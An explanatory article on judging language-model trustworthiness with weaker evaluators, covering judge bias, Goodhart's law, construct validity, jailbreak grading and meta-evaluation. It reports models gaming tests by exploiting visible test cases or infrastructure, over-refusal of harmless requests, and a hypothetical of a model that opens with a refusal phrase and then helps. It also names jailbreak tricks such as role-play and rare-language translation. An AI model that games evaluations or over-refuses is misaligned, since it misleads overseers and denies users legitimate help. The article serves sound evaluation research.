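# Judging whether a language model can be trusted when the judge is weaker than the model

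## What a trustworthiness evaluation is, and when its evaluator is the weaker party

A trustworthiness evaluation tests whether a language model, a program that replies to text with text, has a property that its users rely on. The usual properties are truthfulness (not asserting falsehoods), safety (not helping with harmful requests or giving advice that hurts whoever follows it), fairness (not treating two loan applicants differently because of their names), robustness (not changing its behaviour because of a typing error or a hostile rewording) and privacy (not giving away personal data).

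The procedure is much the same for each property. A tester collects prompts, the model answers them, and an evaluator marks whether each answer has the property. The model's score is the share of answers that do. Tests of fairness and robustness usually need pairs of prompts, because the mark depends on how two answers compare.

A good evaluation score supports less trust than it may seem to. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023) uses David Hays's 1979 definition, in which trust arises from knowing a thing's origin and its functional capacity. An evaluation shows only functional capacity, and only on the tasks in the test. People mostly use the model for other tasks, where its expected performance is unclear.

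### Who marks the answers

The simplest evaluator is a script that compares the model's answer with a stored answer key, which takes no judgement once the key exists. This works for multiple-choice questions about facts but not for a page of medical advice, which can be correct in many different wordings and can be wrong because of a single number. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that rule-based scoring requires a target that someone can write down formally.

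A classifier is a model that labels an answer, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic". It is fast and cheap to run, but it can be biased. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which safety classifiers show bias against Black and queer online communities, which is a problem when the evaluation is testing fairness.

Human evaluators include crowdworkers, who mark answers for a small fee without special training. They do well on tasks that any attentive reader could do well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives image labelling and sentiment as examples, and lists health advice and the analysis of a geopolitical crisis as tasks where non-specialists cannot reliably tell a sound answer from an unsound one. For those tasks a tester wants experts, whose marks (expert labels) usually count as the ground truth. But experts are scarce, and *Metric Match*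 (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each.

Evaluators therefore often use a language-model judge, a second model that receives the answer, some instructions and perhaps a marking scheme, and returns a score or a preference. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Under 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, so model judges are now more common. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. The count covers text generation in general, not just trustworthiness tests, but the economic reasons for using a model judge are the same for both.

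### Four ways to be weaker

A weak evaluator is less able than the model it evaluates at the task being judged, and the difference in their ability is called the capability gap. "Less able" can mean several things, and an evaluator can be weaker in one sense but not in another.

Size is the easiest measure of a judge's strength to look up and the least informative. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, programs that search for sources and write a long report from them. It plants one error in an agent's run and has the judge score the original and the damaged version separately. The judge succeeds if it gives the original the higher score. On errors in the final report, GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), succeeded in 46.5% of cases. Qwen3-235B, nearly twice as large, succeeded in 27.0%, while the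 smaller Qwen3-32B from the same family succeeded in 39.5%.

Accuracy on the task is closer to what matters, but which judge is weaker can depend on the task. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 53.0% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the agents' use of tools, while GPT-OSS-120B caught 27.3%. For reasoning errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 19.3% and GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.7%.

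A judge can also be weaker because it has less information. Suppose a model writes a code patch and a second copy of the same model marks it. If the first copy ran the patch and the second sees only its text, the second lacks the evidence of whether it works. You et al. describe this as a limit of any judge that works from a fixed packet of material, because the files, database records and live web pages that would settle the matter lie outside the packet. They propose a judge with tools, which can run the code or open the page before it decides. Conversely, a ten-line script that runs the patch has information that a much larger model reading only the text lacks.

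An evaluator can also lack time. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written investment reports with those of professional analysts. A preliminary analysis found that grading one report took an annotator tens of hours. Eight domain experts graded 32 reports, with at least two experts grading each, which comes to at least 640 hours even at ten hours per grading. The experts were the study's standard of accuracy, but they could not grade at the scale it needed, so the researchers gave the qualitative grading to GPT-5, which had matched the experts on 80% of paired comparisons (Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched them on 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31.2%).

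Newly released models usually have weaker judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, observe that a new model is likely to be better than its judge in at least some ways, because the judge has to be a model that already exists. New models are also the ones people most want evaluated, since nobody has much experience with them yet.

### When checking is easier than producing

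For some kinds of work, checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a weak evaluator can grade answers it could not have produced. If this were true of all work, the evaluator's weakness would not matter much.

A mathematical proof is the standard example of something easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take decades, but checking it means confirming that each line follows from the lines before it. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, the checker needs no mathematical talent. OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It says its model took about 88 hours to develop the argument and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

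Similarly, someone can write tests for a program without knowing how to write the program itself, and running them may take seconds. The tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so passing them gives less assurance than a finished Lean proof. Debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is based on the hope that a good set-up can make checking easier in other fields too.

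But the advantage depends more on the form of the answer than on the subject, as a recent case in mathematics shows. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs accompanied about 42% of the main results. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a machine check catches but a tired reader misses. It has since revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster that had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

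When there is no Lean proof, an expert has to read the paper, and may not understand it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. OpenAI had conceded months earlier, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

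Checking a proof in Lean also requires an expert. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person who understands both that statement and the theorem the paper announces has to judge whether they match. Often the strong model has also written the formal version, as it did for all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

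A long research report comes with nothing like a Lean proof. To check one claim, the evaluator must find the cited source and read it. To check that the report leaves out nothing important, the evaluator must redo much of the research. On such reports, even the best judge in *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.3-Codex, preferred the undamaged report in only 47.5% of cases. Ties count as failures, so a figure under 50% does not mean that the judge did worse than chance. Two human annotators confirmed every planted error, with high agreement, but they had the large advantage of knowing which error to look for.

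Experts agree much less when they do not know what to look for. In a small test for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, with a wide margin of error (54% to 80%). The paper leans toward reading this as a good result for the judge. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the model judge matched people with general knowledge of a field more closely than it matched specialists in the exact topic. A judge may agree with most readers because it misses the same things they do. Expert labels for long reports are themselves inconsistent, which is a problem whichever judge is used.

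### Two problems, in numbers

Take an invented model and an invented judge. The model gives safe answers to 90% of the prompts in a test. This is its true score, b = 0.90, the figure that reliable expert labels on every answer would show. The judge passes 95% of the safe answers (its true positive rate, p = 0.95) and rejects 40% of the unsafe ones (its true negative rate, q = 0.40). The tester, who cannot afford expert labels on every answer, sees only the share that the judge passes. This proxy score is made up of safe answers that the judge rightly passes and unsafe answers that it wrongly passes:

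proxy score = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − q) = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915

In a test of 1,000 answers the counts look like this.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsafe answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The proxy score is 1.5 points above the true score, a difference that Dorner and colleagues call judge bias. This bias is small only because the 45 safe answers the judge rejects offset most of the 60 unsafe answers it passes. A reader who sees only "91.5% safe" cannot tell that the judge passed six in every ten unsafe answers.

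The letters b, p and q are also theirs. The arithmetic holds for any cheap evaluator, including crowdworkers, that stands in for a costly one. The values of p and q depend on the judge, the model being judged and the set of prompts. If another model's unsafe answers are subtler, the same judge will have a lower q.

In this example, the judge passes 60 unsafe answers because it cannot detect that they are unsafe, not because anyone is trying to fool it. It would pass them even if the model's developer did not know about the judge. This first problem is the ordinary error of a weak evaluator, and a better evaluator reduces it.

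Unlike the first problem, the second may remain even with a better evaluator. Suppose a tester measures safety by counting refusals. Almost anyone can tell a refusal from an answer, so the evaluator rarely makes mistakes. The developer then trains the model to refuse as often as possible, until it refuses everything, including a parent's question about what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. The model gets a perfect score and the count is accurate, but the model has become less safe for that parent. Counting refusals was a tolerable proxy for safety until the developer trained the model to maximize them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

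Together, the two do more damage than either does alone. Training for a high proxy score rewards whatever the judge passes, and a weak judge passes many bad answers. The training therefore removes the unsafe answers the judge catches, while those it misses remain or even multiply. Suppose that training leaves the invented model slightly less safe, with b = 0.88, and that its remaining unsafe answers are mostly ones the judge misses, so that q has dropped to 0.10. With p unchanged, the proxy score is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.944. The proxy score has risen by almost three points, although the true score has fallen by two.

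Even if a tester had measured p and q carefully before the training, working back from 0.944 with those values would give an estimated true score of about 98%, which is ten points too high.

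## Choosing a measure that stands for the claim

In the bleach example, the tester made the mistake before anyone marked an answer, by choosing refusals as the measure of safety. An evaluation therefore has to begin by choosing a suitable measure.

### From a claim to a score

Suppose a developer claims that its model is honest. Nobody can observe honesty directly, so the tester first defines it, for instance as not asserting what the model has grounds to think false. The tester then chooses a behaviour to observe, such as whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user favours a wrong one (researchers call giving way sycophancy). Next, the tester collects test items, say 500 factual questions that the model answers correctly when a neutral user asks, and asks each one again as a user who believes the wrong answer. A reply fails if it endorses the wrong answer. The score is the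 percentage of replies that pass, so a model that passes on 460 of the 500 questions scores 92%.

Each step leaves something out. A model can be dishonest without trying to please the user, such as by claiming to have run a test it never ran. Its answers to quiz questions may not predict what it tells a patient who wants to hear that a lump is harmless. The marking rule passes the reply "You may well be right", which misleads the user without endorsing anything. The count of 40 failures doesn't show whether they were scattered at random or were all the medical questions in the set.

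Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the thing it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where traits such as personality are also hard to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks (published test sets with a marking rule) from six research conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, typically for concepts like "harmlessness". About 12% took their items only from data that was easy to get. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

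One of their examples shows how an innocent choice of questions limits a claim. The AIME is a school mathematics exam taken without a calculator, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles problems with awkward numbers.

Each trust property has a customary proxy, and each proxy has a known gap.

| Property | Common proxy | What it leaves out |
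|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal rate: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses | Whether the other replies contain anything harmful, and whether the model also refuses harmless requests |
| Truthfulness | Match with an answer key | Questions with no settled answer, and lucky guesses |
| Fairness | Demographic parity: every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate | Whether the decisions are right (a model that grants loans by coin toss passes) |
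| Robustness | Accuracy after typing errors or rewording | Hostile wordings that nobody put in the test |
| Privacy | Extraction rate: the share of known training records that a tester gets the model to reproduce | Records that nobody tried, and personal facts that the model infers from other information |

### Safety scores that follow capability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies social scientists' two standard checks on construct validity to language models. Scores on tests of the same thing should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different things should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with tests of general ability, and many of the benchmarks did badly on the second check.

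The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between the models, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

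Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely followed capability. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation between the capability benchmarks themselves. ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2%. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to give way to users more.

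On BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social stereotypes, the choice of items could reverse the correlation between scores and capability. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't identify which person did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The correlation there was −37.3%. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so a model mostly needs to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ includes that half only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used it as a safety metric.

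The choice of formula matters as much. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score, a popular measure of this on which lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy means the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. Only the first part concerns calibration. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always says 85%. It is worse calibrated, yet it gets the better score, 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Across the chat models the Brier score correlated with plain accuracy at 95.5%. The square root of the first part alone correlated with it at 20.1%.

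A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, people who want correct answers benefit. But the score cannot support the narrower claim that a developer made its model safer by some means other than making it more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as that kind of safety progress. Their figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they recommend redoing the analysis as training methods change.

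### What a refusal shows

A jailbreak is a trick, such as a strange role-play or a translation into a rare language, that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Many early papers counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the replies contained no usable instructions.

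They then measured how much automated graders overrate jailbreaks. Five hired labellers scored 1,361 replies from four models to 60 forbidden requests, made using 17 jailbreaks. They treated the median score, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), as correct. A grader that only searched for stock phrases of refusal overrated the replies by 0.484 on average, and a GPT-4 judge with a harmfulness scale overrated them by 0.208. The phrase search also tended to rank the less effective jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo above the more effective ones, with a rank correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking.

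Their own marker uses a language model and a formula with three judgements:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two run from 0 to 1, so a willing but empty reply scores 0. The marker's average bias was 0.012. The typical size of an error is a better guide, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. It was 0.077 for this marker and 0.580 for the phrase search. HarmBench, a classifier that other researchers released at about the same time, did nearly as well as the marker.

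The phrase search failed so badly because jailbreaks tend to damage the answers they obtain. Souly and colleagues showed this with Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. A jailbreak cannot make such a model refuse less, so any change in its score must come from the quality of its replies. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's replies worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

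Even with the better marker, a low score can mean either that the model refused or that it was willing to answer but did not know the answer. In the second case, the claim "this model is safe" could become false as soon as the developer makes the model more knowledgeable.

Refusals can also mislead in the other direction. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests for over-refusal with questions about biological research. In the standard wording, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 97.2% of 180 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80.6%. Opus looks considerably safer by this measure only because it refused more harmless questions. In the 60 trials that used harmless questions, Opus refused 91.7% of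 the time and Sonnet 41.7%, which implies that both models refused in all 120 of the other trials.

The rates also depended on framing. Amazon Nova Pro refused in 0.6% of trials with the standard wording and in 86.7% with one of the four alternatives.

Sometimes the provider's own classifier stops a request before the model can answer or refuse it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these blocks separately from the model's written refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts that models often refuse, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. A tester who wants to know how people experience the product should add the two figures, but should use only the second for a claim about the model.

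### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These failures can occur even when no one is aiming for a high score. When someone is, Goodhart's law also applies. Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down when policymakers used them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

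Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose each model's measured score M is its true score G plus random error. Whoever picks the model with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If both follow a bell curve and the error averages zero, the expected true score is

E[G | M] = μ + k(M − μ), with k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

where μ is the average true score and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Say that a developer's candidate models have true scores averaging 80 with a standard deviation of 3, and that the test's error also has a standard deviation of 3. Then k is one half, and a winner that scored 88 has an expected true score of 84. Nobody cheated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since a tester who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

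The refusal count failed because of extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary models, which refuse some requests and answer others, those that refuse more often may well be safer. But training for the highest possible count leads to a model outside that range, one that refuses every request, including the parent's.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a judge may learn to favour length. A developer who then trains for length gets longer answers that are no more informative.

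Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. A developer who knows that a safety test searches for "I cannot help with that" could train its model to open with those words and then help. The model itself can also be that party. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which frontier models exploited visible test cases or the test infrastructure instead of doing the task.

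When scores rise without a matching improvement, an evaluator cannot tell from that alone which variant is involved, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against naming one from the symptoms. For example, longer answers with higher marks would fit at least three of the four variants. To test for the causal variant, the evaluator can pad some answers without adding information and see whether the judge's marks rise while the experts' do not. Identifying the variant matters because the remedies differ, and correcting for noise would not stop a judge from rewarding padding.

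### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition for when optimising a proxy could do harm. They write π for a policy, a complete rule for how a system behaves, and J(π) for the average reward it earns. In an evaluation, each version of a model is a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

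J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy measure but lowers the true one. The judge's pass rate for the invented model in the previous section meets this condition.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the reward is an incomplete proxy but an unhackable one, because no plan that scores higher on those two rooms cleans fewer rooms overall. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable. How much a proxy can safely omit depends on how valuable the omitted parts are compared with the parts it counts.

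Few proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that choose between behaviours at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards never varies. With a finite set of policies, such as a shortlist of five models, other unhackable proxies always exist, but the tester's proxy may not be one of them.

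The definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if it only misorders two bad policies that no training would ever produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For a language model, the reference could be the version from before the developer trained against the test. This definition is closer to what a tester wants to know, but applying it depends on what policy the training would lead to, which is hard to tell beforehand.

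### If every measure is a proxy

On either definition, a tester might wonder why the choice of proxy matters if every proxy is imperfect and enough optimisation may break it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for much of this premise in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They hold that nobody can completely translate human intentions into a formal objective or locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose systems.

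But proxies differ in how they fail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model as above, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak if the errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the top scores come mostly from huge errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

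A tester can sometimes work out the largest possible error in a score. If 5 of the 500 entries in an answer key are wrong, training cannot make the score differ from the share of correct answers by more than one percentage point. The phrase search has no such limit, because adding one stock sentence to any reply changes its mark.

Maier and colleagues answer that the argument works only for someone who knows what form the error takes. The tester knows this for "correct on these 500 questions", but nobody knows it for "honest", as the difference between the quiz and the patient with the lump shows. The argument therefore succeeds for narrow claims and largely fails for broad ones. It is also stronger for a score that no one trains against. Experiments would have to show how quickly training makes a score less reliable.

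### What the evaluator can choose

An evaluator can pair measures that pull against each other, so that a model cannot do well on both by going to an extreme. The coin-tossing lender passes demographic parity but fails a test of accuracy within each group. For refusals, XSTest combines 250 benign prompts with 200 harmful ones, and *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) turns the results into a single error rate:

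error = (250/450) × share of benign prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts answered

A model that refuses everything has an error of 55.6%, so refusing everything no longer gets the best score. But a model that answers everything has an error of 44.4%, which is lower only because the set contains more benign prompts than harmful ones. It is safer to report the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of answering harmful ones separately, and to set a limit for each.

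An average over many tests can hide a low score on one of them. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factuality, which averages to 0.79. They recommend using the lowest score by default for safety-critical uses. They found that on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models, none of the top five models by average were in the top five by lowest score. But the lowest score can mislead when tests use different scales. On HELM Lite, it often came from a translation test that measures word overlap, on which even good translations score low.

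Where possible, the evaluator should check outcomes instead of appearances, for example by running a code patch or having an expert judge whether the instructions in a jailbroken reply would work. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives the same mark to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented justification. A claim about how the model reasons therefore needs a separate test.

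A tester can also narrow the claim to fit the evidence. "The model is honest" becomes "In September 2026 this version, in English, kept to its correct answer on 92% of 500 quiz questions when the user preferred a wrong one". Gilda and Gilda propose that every score come with such a statement of scope and an expiry date. They cite an estimate that public test questions stay useful for six to twelve months before they leak into training data. Once the questions have leaked, the tester has to replace them before re-running the test. A score can also become outdated because a provider changes the classifier in front of its model or permits what it used to forbid, as OpenAI did with military uses while Souly and colleagues were collecting requests that every provider prohibits.

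## Measuring how well the judge marks answers better than its own

Before relying on a judge's marks, a tester should find out how often they are right. Researchers call this a meta-evaluation. It estimates p, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q, the share of bad answers that it rejects.

### The procedure

The tester first needs answers whose correct marks are known. On checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with stored solutions, a script can mark the answers. On other tasks, the tester can plant an error in a sound answer, which guarantees that the altered version is worse, or pay experts to mark the answers. But checkable tasks may differ from the ones people use the model for, planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, and experts are expensive and sometimes disagree.

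The answers should come from the model under evaluation, because a judge's p and q change with the model it marks.

The tester then has the judge mark the answers and works out p and q separately, because a single agreement rate can hide a large difference between them. The invented judge with p = 0.95 and q = 0.40 agrees with the truth on 895 of its 1,000 answers, or 89.5%. (A judge that passed everything would agree on 90%.) In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a model judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, a similar rate. But the published counts imply that this judge rejected 97% of the bad answers, compared with 40% for the invented judge. The legal judge did worse on good answers, passing only 85% of them and often failing ones that were correct but underspecified. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a small judge bias, since the legal judge's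 proxy score was almost ten points below the true score.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each kept its own pass rate but chose at random which answers to pass. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the invented judge, chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.915 + 0.10 × 0.085 = 0.832, so kappa is only 0.38. The legal judge's kappa is 0.74. Kappa is therefore more informative than raw agreement, though it still doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes.

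Estimating q requires bad answers, and a good model gives few of them. If 90% of its answers are good, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 bad ones, and a measured q of 0.40 could mean a real value from about 0.2 to 0.6. Where true marks are easy to get, the tester can collect more of the model's bad answers. This does not distort the estimate as long as the bad answers collected are a fair sample of all the model's bad answers.

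Finally, the tester splits the results by difficulty and by whether the judge can solve the question. To find out which questions the judge can solve, the tester has it answer them and marks its answers. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad answers to questions it can solve and 20% of bad answers to the rest. If the model's bad answers are split evenly between the two groups, q, the share of bad answers the judge rejects, is 0.55. If the model then improves until only a fifth of its bad answers are to questions the judge can solve, q drops to 0.34, even though the judge hasn't changed.

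### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) made this split with real judges in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each answer and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. The annotators had already marked these models' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

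The table gives each judge's agreement with the human marks, measured by kappa, when it marked one answer at a time, with and without a human-written reference answer.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
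| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. The same judges marked the same answers far better with a reference, so they did poorly mostly because they didn't know the right answer, not because those answers were harder to mark. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could mark better with a reference than GPT-4o could without one.

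The models are old, and none was far stronger than GPT-4o. Still, the result probably also applies to a weak judge assessing a strong model, because a judge given a question it cannot answer is in much the same position.

The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had altered to be wrong. A tester can therefore save effort by having a model draft the references, but a person still has to check them. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 references that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions, they found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Using the judge's own unchecked answer as the reference can make its judgments less reliable. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions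 it had got wrong, its kappa fell from 0.30 without a reference to 0.16 with its own answer as the reference.

A judge may also fail to follow its reference. Lee et al. (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. A correct reference can also contradict a weak judge that has learned something false. The last column of the table suggests that judges usually, but not always, follow the reference in that case.

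A detailed marking scheme can help in a similar way. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests models on long financial tasks, giving the judge such a scheme raised the correlation between its scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.63.

All this help has to come from someone who knows what a good answer looks like. The financial professionals needed about an hour for each question and reference. If no available expert can answer a question, the tester has no reference to give the judge, and the third column of the table applies again.

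When a judge has no reference answers, its errors tend to favour the model it evaluates. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala in which such judges gave wrong answers too much credit. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was to pass answers that people had failed, even though both used the same marking scheme. The paper calls slight leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. In a safety test, strictness is preferable because a lenient judge passes unsafe answers.

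### Errors in long reports

A long report may have no reference answer, so *Time to REFLECT* tested judges on 140 errors planted in agents' reasoning, 132 in their tool use and 200 in their final reports. The best of its 14 judges caught 54.5% of the tool-use errors, and no judge caught half of the reasoning errors or half of the report errors.

Performance varied greatly within each group too. GPT-5.4 caught 90.9% of the tool errors classed as structural, a small category, but 37.0% of those classed under groundedness. The paper describes checking evidence as an especially weak point. A tester who wants to know whether a report's sources support its claims should therefore not rely on a judge's average over all types of error.

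Four judges scored each step of the agent's run, or each part of the report, separately, and most did better than when they marked the whole at once. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for reasoning errors and from 38.0% to 55.3% for reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4% for reasoning errors and from 32.5% to 56.9% for reports. Marking the whole at once worked better for failures that no single passage reveals, such as a report that drifts away from the question, so it seems sensible to do both.

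These figures are not values of q, because the judges never had to pass or fail anything. A judge that gives the original 7 and the damaged copy 6 counts as successful even if both scores are above the tester's pass mark. A judge may also notice an error but give both versions a 7 because its scale is too coarse. Some of the gain from marking in pieces may therefore come from finer scores, which produce fewer ties. To get q, a tester would have to set a pass mark and count how many damaged reports fall below it.

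### Judges trained on older answers

Developers often train a model to judge using answers from existing models, and the judge then has to mark the answers of newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided the answering models into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems on a single attempt, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. Each test item was a pair of answers by the same model, one right and one wrong. The judge had to pick the right answer in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

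Here are the results for the largest judge, Mistral-24B, when trained both to imitate good judgements and to prefer them to bad ones. None of the test questions appeared in its training.

| Judge | On weaker models' answers | On stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

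Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, using three methods for each. The nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers all did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the stronger models' answers. The researchers conclude that such judges are not future-proof.

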